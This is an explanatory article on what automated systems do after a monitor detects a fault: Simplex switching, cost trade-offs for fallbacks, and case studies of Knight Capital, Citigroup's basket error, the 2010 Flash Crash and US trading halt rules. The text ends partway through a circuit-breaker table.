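# Fail-safe responses for autonomous systems: what to do after a monitor detects a problem in trading, driving and power grids

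## Monitors, fallbacks and safe states

A fail-safe response is what an automated system does after a monitor detects that it may be failing. For example, a trading program stops sending orders, a driverless car pulls over, or a solar installation disconnects from the grid. The response deserves as much attention as the detection because it happens quickly, is based on incomplete information, and can cause harm of its own.

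Thomas Dietterich's 2017 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, listed driving, share trading and control of the power grid among the high-stakes uses of artificial intelligence, along with surgery and weapons. The time available to react differs between these uses. Automated trading is so much faster than human trading that, as Dietterich pointed out, nobody can check each trade and step in before an error does damage. In a car, there are usually seconds to react. For the grid, he mentioned search methods, then under development, that would respond to equipment failures fast enough to prevent large blackouts.

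Much of the automation in these fields involves no AI. Many trading systems and protective devices on the grid contain no learned model, which is a program that gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The same terms describe failures in systems with and without learned models.

A monitor is a part of a system, or a separate system, that watches for faults, unfamiliar conditions or dangerous behaviour and raises an alarm. It can be a simple cap on the number of orders per second or a neural network that scores how unusual camera images are. The fallback is the action or simpler controller that takes over after an alarm. Most fallbacks are meant to bring the system to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing serious harm. For automated vehicles, engineers call this a minimal risk condition. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong,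 so the fallback causes disruption without any benefit.

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something in it fails. The classic example is a train's air brake, in which air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous. Flight controls have to work this way, since an airliner in the air has no safe state to go to. Many systems fall between the two, because whether a state is safe can depend on the surroundings. A stopped car is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway at night.

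### From an alarm to an action

Researchers have done far more work on raising the alarm than on what follows it. Dietterich's own research shows the imbalance quite well. He described it in an interview with Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funded the project. (The page bears the date 2016, but the interview mentions a conference paper of 2018, so it must be later.)

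Dietterich's research concerns what he calls the open category problem. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will assign anything it is shown to one of those thousand, even an object of a kind that was not in its training data. Dietterich's group calls such objects aliens. The group gives every object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold is hard because nobody has a labelled collection of all the aliens a car might encounter. The group instead uses a large unlabelled sample of what vehicles encounter and an estimate of the fraction of aliens in it. If the estimate is not below the true fraction, the method will, with high probability, catch a chosen share of the aliens, such as 99%.

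After the alarm, the system takes what the interview describes as a pre-determined safety action, but the interview is less precise about what that action should be. In Kumar's paraphrase, the fallback depends on the machine, so a self-driving car needs a different one from an autonomous weapon. Dietterich's example of a working fallback is Google's car, in which a backup system slows the vehicle and pulls it over if the computers lose power. But stopping can also be wrong. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, then before braking hard the system would have to consider the ice, the cars behind it and whether they can brake in time.

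Dietterich said that there is "no universal solution to the safety problem", but that some actions are safer than others and, generally speaking, "removing energy from the system is a good idea". A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car that has slowed to half its speed hits with a quarter of the energy. It is less clear what the advice means in trading or on a power grid. A trading firm that stops sending orders still owns whatever it has bought, and the value of those holdings keeps changing. When a device on a grid stops supplying power, that power has to come from somewhere else immediately. The rule is a reasonable starting point for machines that do damage by moving, but whether it applies to other systems needs to be checked case by case.

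Official guidance has the same gap. The University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes* is part of a guide to assurance, the work of showing with evidence that a robotic or autonomous system is safe enough to use. The page sets the objective of defining the safe response to potentially unsafe changes. Its one substantive point is that handing control back to an operator may be the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. As of September 2025, the "Practical guidance" section said only "To be determined". This suggests that general guidance is lacking, although one unfinished web page is weak evidence about a whole field, and particular industries have detailed rules of their own.

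*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report for the US National Academies, distinguishes reliability, robustness and resilience, using vehicles, medical robots and the power grid as examples. Reliability is good performance under expected conditions, robustness is good performance when conditions drift somewhat from those expected, and resilience is the ability to perform or recover when conditions are unexpected or unpredicted. The committee judged that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, have more recently turned to robustness, and have left resilience, where fallbacks mostly belong, "largely unaddressed". This was the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, so some of the gap may have narrowed since.

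Traditional safety engineering includes a step for choosing the fallback. Dietterich's (2025) lecture slides, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, illustrate the standard sequence with a lorry on a motorway. The engineers define where the system will operate, break that domain into scenarios, and list the hazards in each. If a car cuts in from the left, for example, the lorry may hit it, brake and be hit from behind, or leave the road. The engineers then settle what level of risk society will accept, and fix the fallback conditions only after that, when they develop mitigations. On this view, the lack of a universal fallback is unsurprising, because the right one follows from a hazard analysis, which always covers one system in one setting.

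### Switching while the fallback can still work

The simplest rule for combining a normal controller with a fallback is to run the normal controller until the monitor detects a problem, then switch to the fallback.

The best-known design for switching to a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha observed that engineers want control software to perform well, which tends to require complexity, but also want proof that it works, which tends to require simplicity. His design uses a separate controller for each goal. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time, while a simple controller, slower or cruder but well understood, stands ready. Switching logic monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller when the complex one is about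 to take the machine somewhere dangerous.

Here, "dangerous" means that the machine is about to leave its recovery region, which Sha defines as the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine back without breaking any limit on the way. The switch has to come before the machine leaves that region, because once it has broken a limit, it may be too late for any controller to save it.

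For a machine whose behaviour is close to linear, engineers can calculate such a region. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the machine's state, such as how far its position and speed are from their targets. The engineers look for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx is positive everywhere except at the target and always shrinks while the simple controller is running. The states with V(x) at or below 1 form an ellipsoid around the target, and a machine that starts inside it under the simple controller stays inside because V can only fall. If the engineers also scale P so that the ellipsoid fits within the machine's operating limits, recovery from any state inside it is certain, as long as the model of the machine is correct. The switching logic computes V at each step and switches to the simple controller before V can pass 1.

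The same problem can arise in a car, as these invented figures show. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A half-second delay between the alarm and the brakes adds 10 metres, so a monitor that fires 100 metres short of an obstacle leaves ample room. On ice, the brakes may slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, which raises the total to 210 metres. The same monitor then fires 110 metres too late. The alarm and the brakes both work, but the switching point has stayed the same while the region from which braking can succeed has shrunk.

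A fallback therefore also constrains normal operation. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the flight envelope that the secondary controller can handle, even when the normal controller is working perfectly. Dietterich's lorry applies the same idea more simply, by keeping a minimum following distance and slowing down when another vehicle overtakes it. Both precautions make every trip slightly longer, but they preserve the room needed for emergency braking.

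In principle, the architecture suits learned models because it requires so little of the complex controller. The textbook chapter *Safety* advises engineers to regard learned models as fundamentally unreliable components and to build a safe system around them. Their error rates explain why. The National Academies committee notes that a leading image classifier is right 97.0% of the time on a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap alone. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that, at a webinar on the committee's findings, Dietterich reached the same conclusion as Sha, that the design has to detect when a mistake is probably under way and switch to a more reliable backup.

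But Simplex depends on accurate information about the machine and its surroundings, which learned perception can fail to provide. Its great advantage is that the switching logic works without a diagnosis of why the complex controller is misbehaving, but it still requires the true state of the system. Aircraft measure speed with instruments whose errors are well studied, whereas a car detects pedestrians with a learned model. If that model misses a pedestrian, a switching rule that relies on it will treat the road as clear and leave the normal controller in charge. The National Academies committee notes the same circularity in detectors that check whether a vehicle is still within the conditions it was built for, since these may also contain learned components and so will make errors of their own.

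Engineers also cannot count on a separate novelty detector to catch what the main model misses. Deep networks learn only the features that their training task requires, so a network may represent a new kind of object the same way as a familiar one. Dietterich's slides show an experiment in which a network learned six classes from a standard image collection and was then tested on images from four new classes. Many of the new images fell within the clusters of familiar ones, so no distance threshold could separate them. Dietterich says that larger models with more varied training data do better, but that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

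### Weighing the fallback against carrying on

Suppose the monitor has fired in time. Whether to obey it is then a question of cost. The National Academies committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and the simplest such function multiplies the two. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Let R be the cost of falling back when the fault is real, A the cost of falling back on a false alarm, and C the cost of carrying on with the fault. Carrying on after a false alarm costs nothing. Falling back is then the cheaper choice on average if

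p × R + (1 − p) × A < p × C

Suppose p = 0.1 and, in invented units, C = 1,000, R = 100 and A = 20. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 from falling back and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from carrying on. The system should therefore fall back, even though nine alarms in ten are false. Now suppose the monitor is just as accurate, but falling back causes a loss of 500 whether or not the fault is real. The expected loss from carrying on is still 100, so the system should ignore the alarm.

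Rearranging the inequality gives the probability above which an alarm deserves obedience:

p > A ÷ (A + C − R)

This holds as long as C is larger than R, because no probability can justify a fallback that does as much harm as the fault. The threshold is 20 ÷ 920, or about 2%, with the cheap fallback and 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%, with the expensive one. The more expensive the fallback, the better the monitor has to be. Making the fallback cheaper can be a better use of effort than making the monitor more accurate, although most of the research is about monitors.

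The formula is most useful for showing which numbers matter. As a recipe it has serious gaps, beginning with p, which engineers rarely know and easily confuse with the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal checks, then 100,000 checks with 100 real faults will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Dietterich's guarantee, as he describes it, covers the share of aliens that the detector catches and does not limit false alarms. The 9% figure also depends on knowing how common faults are, and there is no record to count from for conditions that nobody has met before. Not knowing p matters little when the threshold is 2%, since almost any sensible guess is higher, but at a threshold of 50% the outcome depends on the guess.

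The inequality also covers only two options, but many systems have intermediate ones. The National Academies committee gives the example of a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. This small action provides information that moves p closer to 0 or 1 before the vehicle has to make the more consequential choice. The approach requires time and a system that becomes safer as it slows.

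The formula also gives a frequent small loss the same weight as a rare catastrophe if the product of probability and cost is the same, although safety engineers treat them differently. Dietterich said in the webinar Frueh reported that machine-learning researchers look mostly at average accuracy, while in safety-critical systems the concern is the worst case. In practice, engineers therefore set a limit on tolerable risk, and the design has to stay below it even when the averages favour a riskier option. Dietterich's illustrative limit for the lorry is one death in 100 million hours.

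The right response also depends on whose costs are counted. If the operator bears only 20 of the 500 that the fallback costs whether or not the alarm is real, strangers bear the other 480. If the operator would also have to pay the full 1,000 for a fault, it compares 20 with an expected loss of 100 from carrying on, and falls back at every alarm. When everybody's losses are counted, the fallback costs 500 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so the system should have carried on. An operator can therefore follow the formula and still choose wrongly for everyone else, because it leaves out costs it doesn't bear. It can also carry on when it should fall back, if the fallback is expensive for the operator and the fault would mostly hurt other people.

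Finally, R and A are the costs of one unit falling back while everything else operates normally. Traffic can go round one stopped car, but a hundred cars that stop within the same few streets may block every way round and cause much more than a hundred times the disruption. Units that share software or depend on the same signal are also likely to raise their alarms together, because whatever sets off one monitor reaches all of them. Even if each unit uses an accurate p and accurate costs, the combined result can be worse than if none of them had responded. A monitor inside one car or inverter can't detect how many others are about to fall back, so somebody has to plan for simultaneous fallbacks beforehand, at the level of the fleet, the market or the grid.

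## Stopping one firm's trading: Knight Capital, 2012

A single trading firm is the simplest case because it can stop its own program without coordinating with anyone. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share broker, took about 45 minutes to stop a malfunctioning program. In that time the program traded 397 million shares by mistake, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The fault was in conventional software, not a learned model. The figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

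### How the old code came back

The program, called SMARS, was a router. It split each customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders and sent those to wherever shares were available. In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a scheme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange planned to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

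Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, nothing would stop the child orders when the parent order was complete, but this did no harm while Power Peg was switched off.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The flag would now make seven servers run the new code and the eighth run Power Peg.

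From about 8:01 a.m., orders meant for early trading triggered automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the faulty function, and it did no damage until trading began at 9:30. By then, Knight's system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Whether 97 emails would have stood out depends on how many such messages the group received on a normal day.

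When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders in rapid sequence and kept sending them after a parent order was filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this to SMARS. The router turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks (shares it owned) and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others (shares it had sold without having them and would need to buy).

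In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Repairing the router while it ran

When the market opened, senior staff saw in PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, that the positions were building up. PMON displayed trades after they had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

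The positions were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm added an average of about $150 million of unwanted positions a minute that morning, a pace that would pass $2 million in under a second. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

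Knight had no procedure for what to do next. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Going back to the previous version was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the first day of a new program and this is a common response to a bad update. But the previous version had been safe only because no incoming orders carried the flag. Orders with the flag were now arriving, so the old software was no longer the known, tested system the team might have expected.

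Repairing a system while it runs is usually a poor fallback, because the fault continues for an unknown time and the repair works only if the diagnosis is right. A Simplex switch needs no diagnosis. The equivalent for a trading program is to disconnect it before looking for the cause.

Judging by the earlier cost formula, that decision should have been easy. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute, so ten more minutes of searching would cost about $100 million. Suppose that disconnecting SMARS for those ten minutes would have cost $1 million (an invented figure) in lost business, whether or not anything was wrong. Disconnecting is then cheaper if the probability of a real fault is above 1%. Staff didn't know the eventual loss, but they could see that something was badly wrong. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to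 disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders to the market.

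### What a halt does

The first step in a firm-level halt is to block new orders. The block belongs at the gateway, the last point before an order leaves the firm, because an earlier check cannot catch faults that arise after it. Knight had checks on the orders going into SMARS but no adequate ones on the orders coming out. The gateway must still let cancellations through. If staff shut down the whole program, they may be unable to cancel orders it has already sent.

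Next, the firm cancels its resting orders, which are offers waiting at an exchange for someone to accept them. They remain valid even if the program that sent them has stopped. Some will trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm needs the exchanges' final reports to be sure what it owns.

There is no automatic answer for what to do with the positions. Knight's long and short holdings nearly balanced. It was about $350 million long overall, so a general fall in share prices would have cost it fairly little. Yet it lost more than $350 million. Gains on some stocks need not offset losses on others, and Knight's own trading had probably moved many of the prices at which it bought and sold.

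A firm in this position can sell quickly and push prices further against itself, or sell slowly and risk prices changing in the meantime. Holding the shares also ties up capital, and the SEC found that Knight had significant problems meeting its capital requirements after the incident. Knight tried to have the trades annulled but had little success.

The firm could also hedge, which means making a trade whose gains should offset the losses on another. But this requires sending new orders, which the halt has just blocked, so the firm needs a separate way to trade, controlled by people who know what it holds. A program that sold everything automatically after an alarm would be dangerous if the fault were in the firm's record of its positions. PMON's reports were so inaccurate that morning that such a program might have sold shares Knight did not own.

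A halt can also leave a hedge half-finished. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the London broking arm of the US bank Citigroup describes a small example from May 2018. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and large investment firms.) A client wanted to move a holding from another bank, so Citigroup had to place offsetting orders to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both because each was worth more than its limit of €20 million.

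Citigroup's staff at first saw only that the purchase had been rejected. They split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, before the closing auction ended. They noticed afterwards that the matching sale had also been rejected. The exchange's limit had worked as intended on each order, but the staff's response left the bank with a purchase and no sale to offset it. The purchase had pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

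### The rules on blocks and kill switches

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), was already in force when Knight failed. It has applied since July 2011 to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have clearly wrong prices or sizes, or duplicate earlier orders. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

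Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls, including its plans for responding to incidents.

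The EU explicitly requires a kill switch in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also called RTS 6. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys summarises Article 12, in the version the UK kept after leaving the EU, as a duty to maintain an effective kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders. As summarised, the duty does not specify what the firm should do with shares it has already bought or sold.

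Exchanges also offer kill switches, which can block a firm's new orders and cancel its resting ones even when the firm's own systems are too damaged to carry out instructions. But each exchange controls only the orders in its own market, and Knight's router was trading in several markets at once, so staff would have had to stop it at each one.

With cancel-on-disconnect, the firm's and the exchange's computers regularly send each other short messages, and the exchange automatically cancels the firm's resting orders if the firm's messages stop for a set time. This prevents others from trading at old prices that the firm can no longer change. However, a brief network fault can also trigger the cancellation, which may remove one half of a hedge when nothing is wrong with the trading program. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have stopped Knight by itself, because SMARS remained connected throughout,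 but it would have made disconnecting safer by also clearing the resting orders.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

A mistake at Citigroup's London broking arm on 2 May 2022 tested a much fuller set of controls. A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader was preparing to sell a basket of European shares to hedge part of the resulting exposure. The trader meant to sell $58 million worth but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how this created an order for $444 billion. (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, regulates how UK financial firms behave in the markets.)

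A coincidence then hid the error. The trader checked the order's value in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected.

Citigroup's order-entry software had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. It listed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked OK on a second window that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

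The FCA's figures make it possible to follow the basket through the controls:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The execution system refused orders | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

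The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Only $1.4 billion of the rest had sold when the trader cancelled, partly because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, but that was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

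Warnings that depended on people did little to stop the order. The desk that normally monitored these orders had handed the job to another desk because staff were on leave. The second desk received an alert for each of 284 very large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff called around the firm and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email about 20 minutes after the order had ended and followed it up four hours later. The trader found the mistake alone, after noticing an unexpected position in a risk report, and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it began trading.

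A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket at the start. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had not. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The bank restored the 5% threshold within days and introduced a hard block at $4 billion per basket. It also lowered the limit for each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. In 2024 the FCA fined it about £27.8 million and the PRA about £33.9 million, partly because the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

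The new basket limit would have prevented this incident, but it is still 69 times the size of the intended order. Hard blocks have to leave room for genuine large trades, so catching smaller mistakes depends on people reading the soft warnings.

### Recent reviews and learned models

Regulators have since become more specific about what should happen after an alarm. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading. It also recommends that firms add up child orders and check the total against the parent. If a parent order were for 1,000 shares and each child order for 100, the check would reject the eleventh child order. This check would have caught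 the Power Peg fault if Knight had applied it where orders left SMARS.

ESMA treats the kill switch as one of several responses. A firm might stop an algorithm in one share, in one market or for one client before stopping it everywhere or withdrawing from the market. A partial stop disrupts less trading, so staff have less reason to hesitate over a doubtful alarm. But it depends on knowing which part has failed, and Knight's staff did not know. ESMA also expects firms to have written procedures for different kinds of alarm, and an independent risk function that monitors trading alongside the trader. It does not think an IT department can fill that role.

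The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but at some it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator used attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm, with two of the ten. These findings concern preparation, which does not guarantee a good response under pressure. The review did not address learned models.

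ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional software then acts on the signals, often without a person in between. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a report by an industry standards body based on discussions with its members, is more cautious. It describes learned models mostly as parts of larger systems, for example to forecast prices, and states that generative AI is not currently understood to be used for direct trading. Both accounts can be true, because the model that suggests a trade does not have to be the one that carries it out. FMSB's members also have an interest in presenting their existing controls as sufficient.

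The first steps of a halt are much the same for a learned model. FMSB points out that limits on price, order size and losses operate at the gateway, outside the model, so they apply regardless of how an order was generated. They are less useful against a model that makes many ordinary-looking trades that are all slightly wrong, because each trade may stay within the limits until the accumulated loss reaches a threshold.

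Restarting a complex model is also harder. Knight's engineers could eventually trace their fault to a particular server and piece of code, but FMSB expects practical limits on how far anyone can explain a complex model's decisions. It therefore recommends watching the model's outputs and relying on independent controls. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. A firm that retrained a faulty model and returned it to the market without testing it would repeat Knight's mistake of making untested changes to a system that was still trading.

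## Halting a whole market: the Flash Crash of 2010 and the rules that followed

Knight could have stopped its own program, but no single firm can stop a market-wide fall in prices. A firm that withdraws to protect itself may also leave nobody to fill other people's orders. This happened in the US during the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

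The main account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of the report's executive summary.

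### A large order and too few buyers

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, reports that orders waiting to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

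At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program contained no learned model and followed a fixed rule that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

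The rule was weak because high trading volume does not mean that there are many buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, had bought about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, many with one another. At 9%, that volume alone required the mutual fund to sell about 12,600 more contracts, even though the high-frequency traders were reducing their holdings.

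The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. It then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, and by 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

### Five seconds without trading

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic pauses trading when such a chain would move the price more than a preset amount.

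Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price reopened near 1,056.50 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4%, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. The mutual fund's program kept selling as the price rose. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51. So the price recovered because more people were willing to buy, not because the large seller had stopped.

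A pause is meant to give traders who see a price fall by 5% in four minutes time to find out whether the price is real, whether there has been news and how much their firm can afford to buy. Sellers may also reconsider. It is impossible to know whether the E-mini would have recovered at the same moment without the pause, since its price was already far below its level of a few minutes earlier and might have attracted buyers anyway. But the recovery followed the pause, which fits this explanation, and a five-second pause is so short that even frequent false alarms would do little harm.

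The E-mini also trades on only one exchange, so the pause stopped all trading in it. US shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 a pause on one did not stop trading on the others.

### Firms that paused by themselves

As the E-mini began to recover, a second crisis started in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond certain thresholds. At about 2:45 p.m. many of these systems paused, and staff had to decide whether to restart them.

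In long interviews afterward, the firms told SEC teams that their staff had not known whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. They could not trade safely on faulty data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. Some were close to their risk limits. Others worried that exchanges would later annul some of their trades, leaving them with purchases and no matching sales. Because so many kinds of security had fallen together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

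Some firms returned with less attractive prices, some traded a few stocks by hand, and a significant number left the market. Customers' sell orders kept arriving. Berman described how shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. He suggested that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount might have stopped the fall, but nobody bought that much. The share price then rose by more than 25% in five minutes.

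In some stocks the only quotes left were placeholders. Market makers, the firms that undertake to quote both a buying and a selling price, had to keep quoting even when they did not want to trade, so they posted prices such as one cent or $100,000 that they did not expect anyone to accept. Orders to trade at any price then went through at these quotes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the earlier price.

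Each firm had good reasons to pause, but the pauses hurt customers whose sell orders then had no buyers. The firms' pauses mainly removed offers to buy while other people's orders to sell stayed active, whereas a pause by the exchange stops both. Berman concluded that the firms had paused at different times and in different ways, and that the market needed a common pause. CME Group (2010) also urged regulators to require brief pauses like Stop Logic in all share markets.

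### Price bands for a single stock

The SEC first approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The rule covered the S&P 500 at first and later about twice as many companies, and it paused about a dozen stocks in its first months. The exchanges later replaced it with limit up-limit down, or LULD, which sets a moving range of permitted prices for each stock. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), LULD is meant to guard against erroneous trades and momentary gaps in buying or selling, while trading pauses allow for price moves that have a real cause.

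The range is calculated from a reference price. After the market has opened, this is the average price of trades in the previous five minutes, according to the NYSE. Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs* gives the range as 5% either side of that price for the most heavily traded stocks (Tier 1) and 10% for most others, provided the stock closed above $3 the day before. Cheaper stocks have wider ranges.

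Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00. Its lower band is 25 × 0.95 = $23.75 and its upper band is 25 × 1.05 = $26.25. No exchange may carry out a trade outside that range. A large seller then pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75. Because this equals the lower band, the stock enters a limit state. Buyers can still buy at that price.

The limit state lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. If some of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a five-minute pause, and every other exchange stops trading the stock too. The listing exchange may extend the pause by another five minutes, according to the LULD Plan website. The stock then reopens with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them at one price. If that price is $23.00,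 the new bands are $21.85 and $24.15.

The 15-second wait tests whether the alarm is false before trading is paused. If the price fell because of a typing error, other traders have a strong reason to buy at $23.75, and the stock leaves the limit state without a pause. If there are good reasons for a lower price, few people will buy, and the pause gives everyone time to work out what the stock is worth.

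In one case, people decide whether to pause trading. Suppose the highest bid is $23.50 and the lowest offer is $23.90. The bid is below the band, so nobody can trade at it, but the offer has not reached the band, so the 15-second clock does not start. In this situation, called a straddle state, the listing exchange may declare a pause but does not have to. The current version of these daytime rules appears in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

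Because the reference price follows recent trades, the bands restrict only fast moves. A stock that loses 2% every five minutes would stay inside its bands and be about 21% cheaper after an hour. This is a reasonable choice because a slow fall gives people time to think, but the bands therefore don't limit how far a price can fall in a day.

### Thresholds for the whole market

A separate rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, does limit the fall in a day. It compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. If the index had closed at 6,000 (an invented figure), the thresholds would be as follows:

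| Fall from previous close | Index level | Response |
|---|---:|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | The same |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

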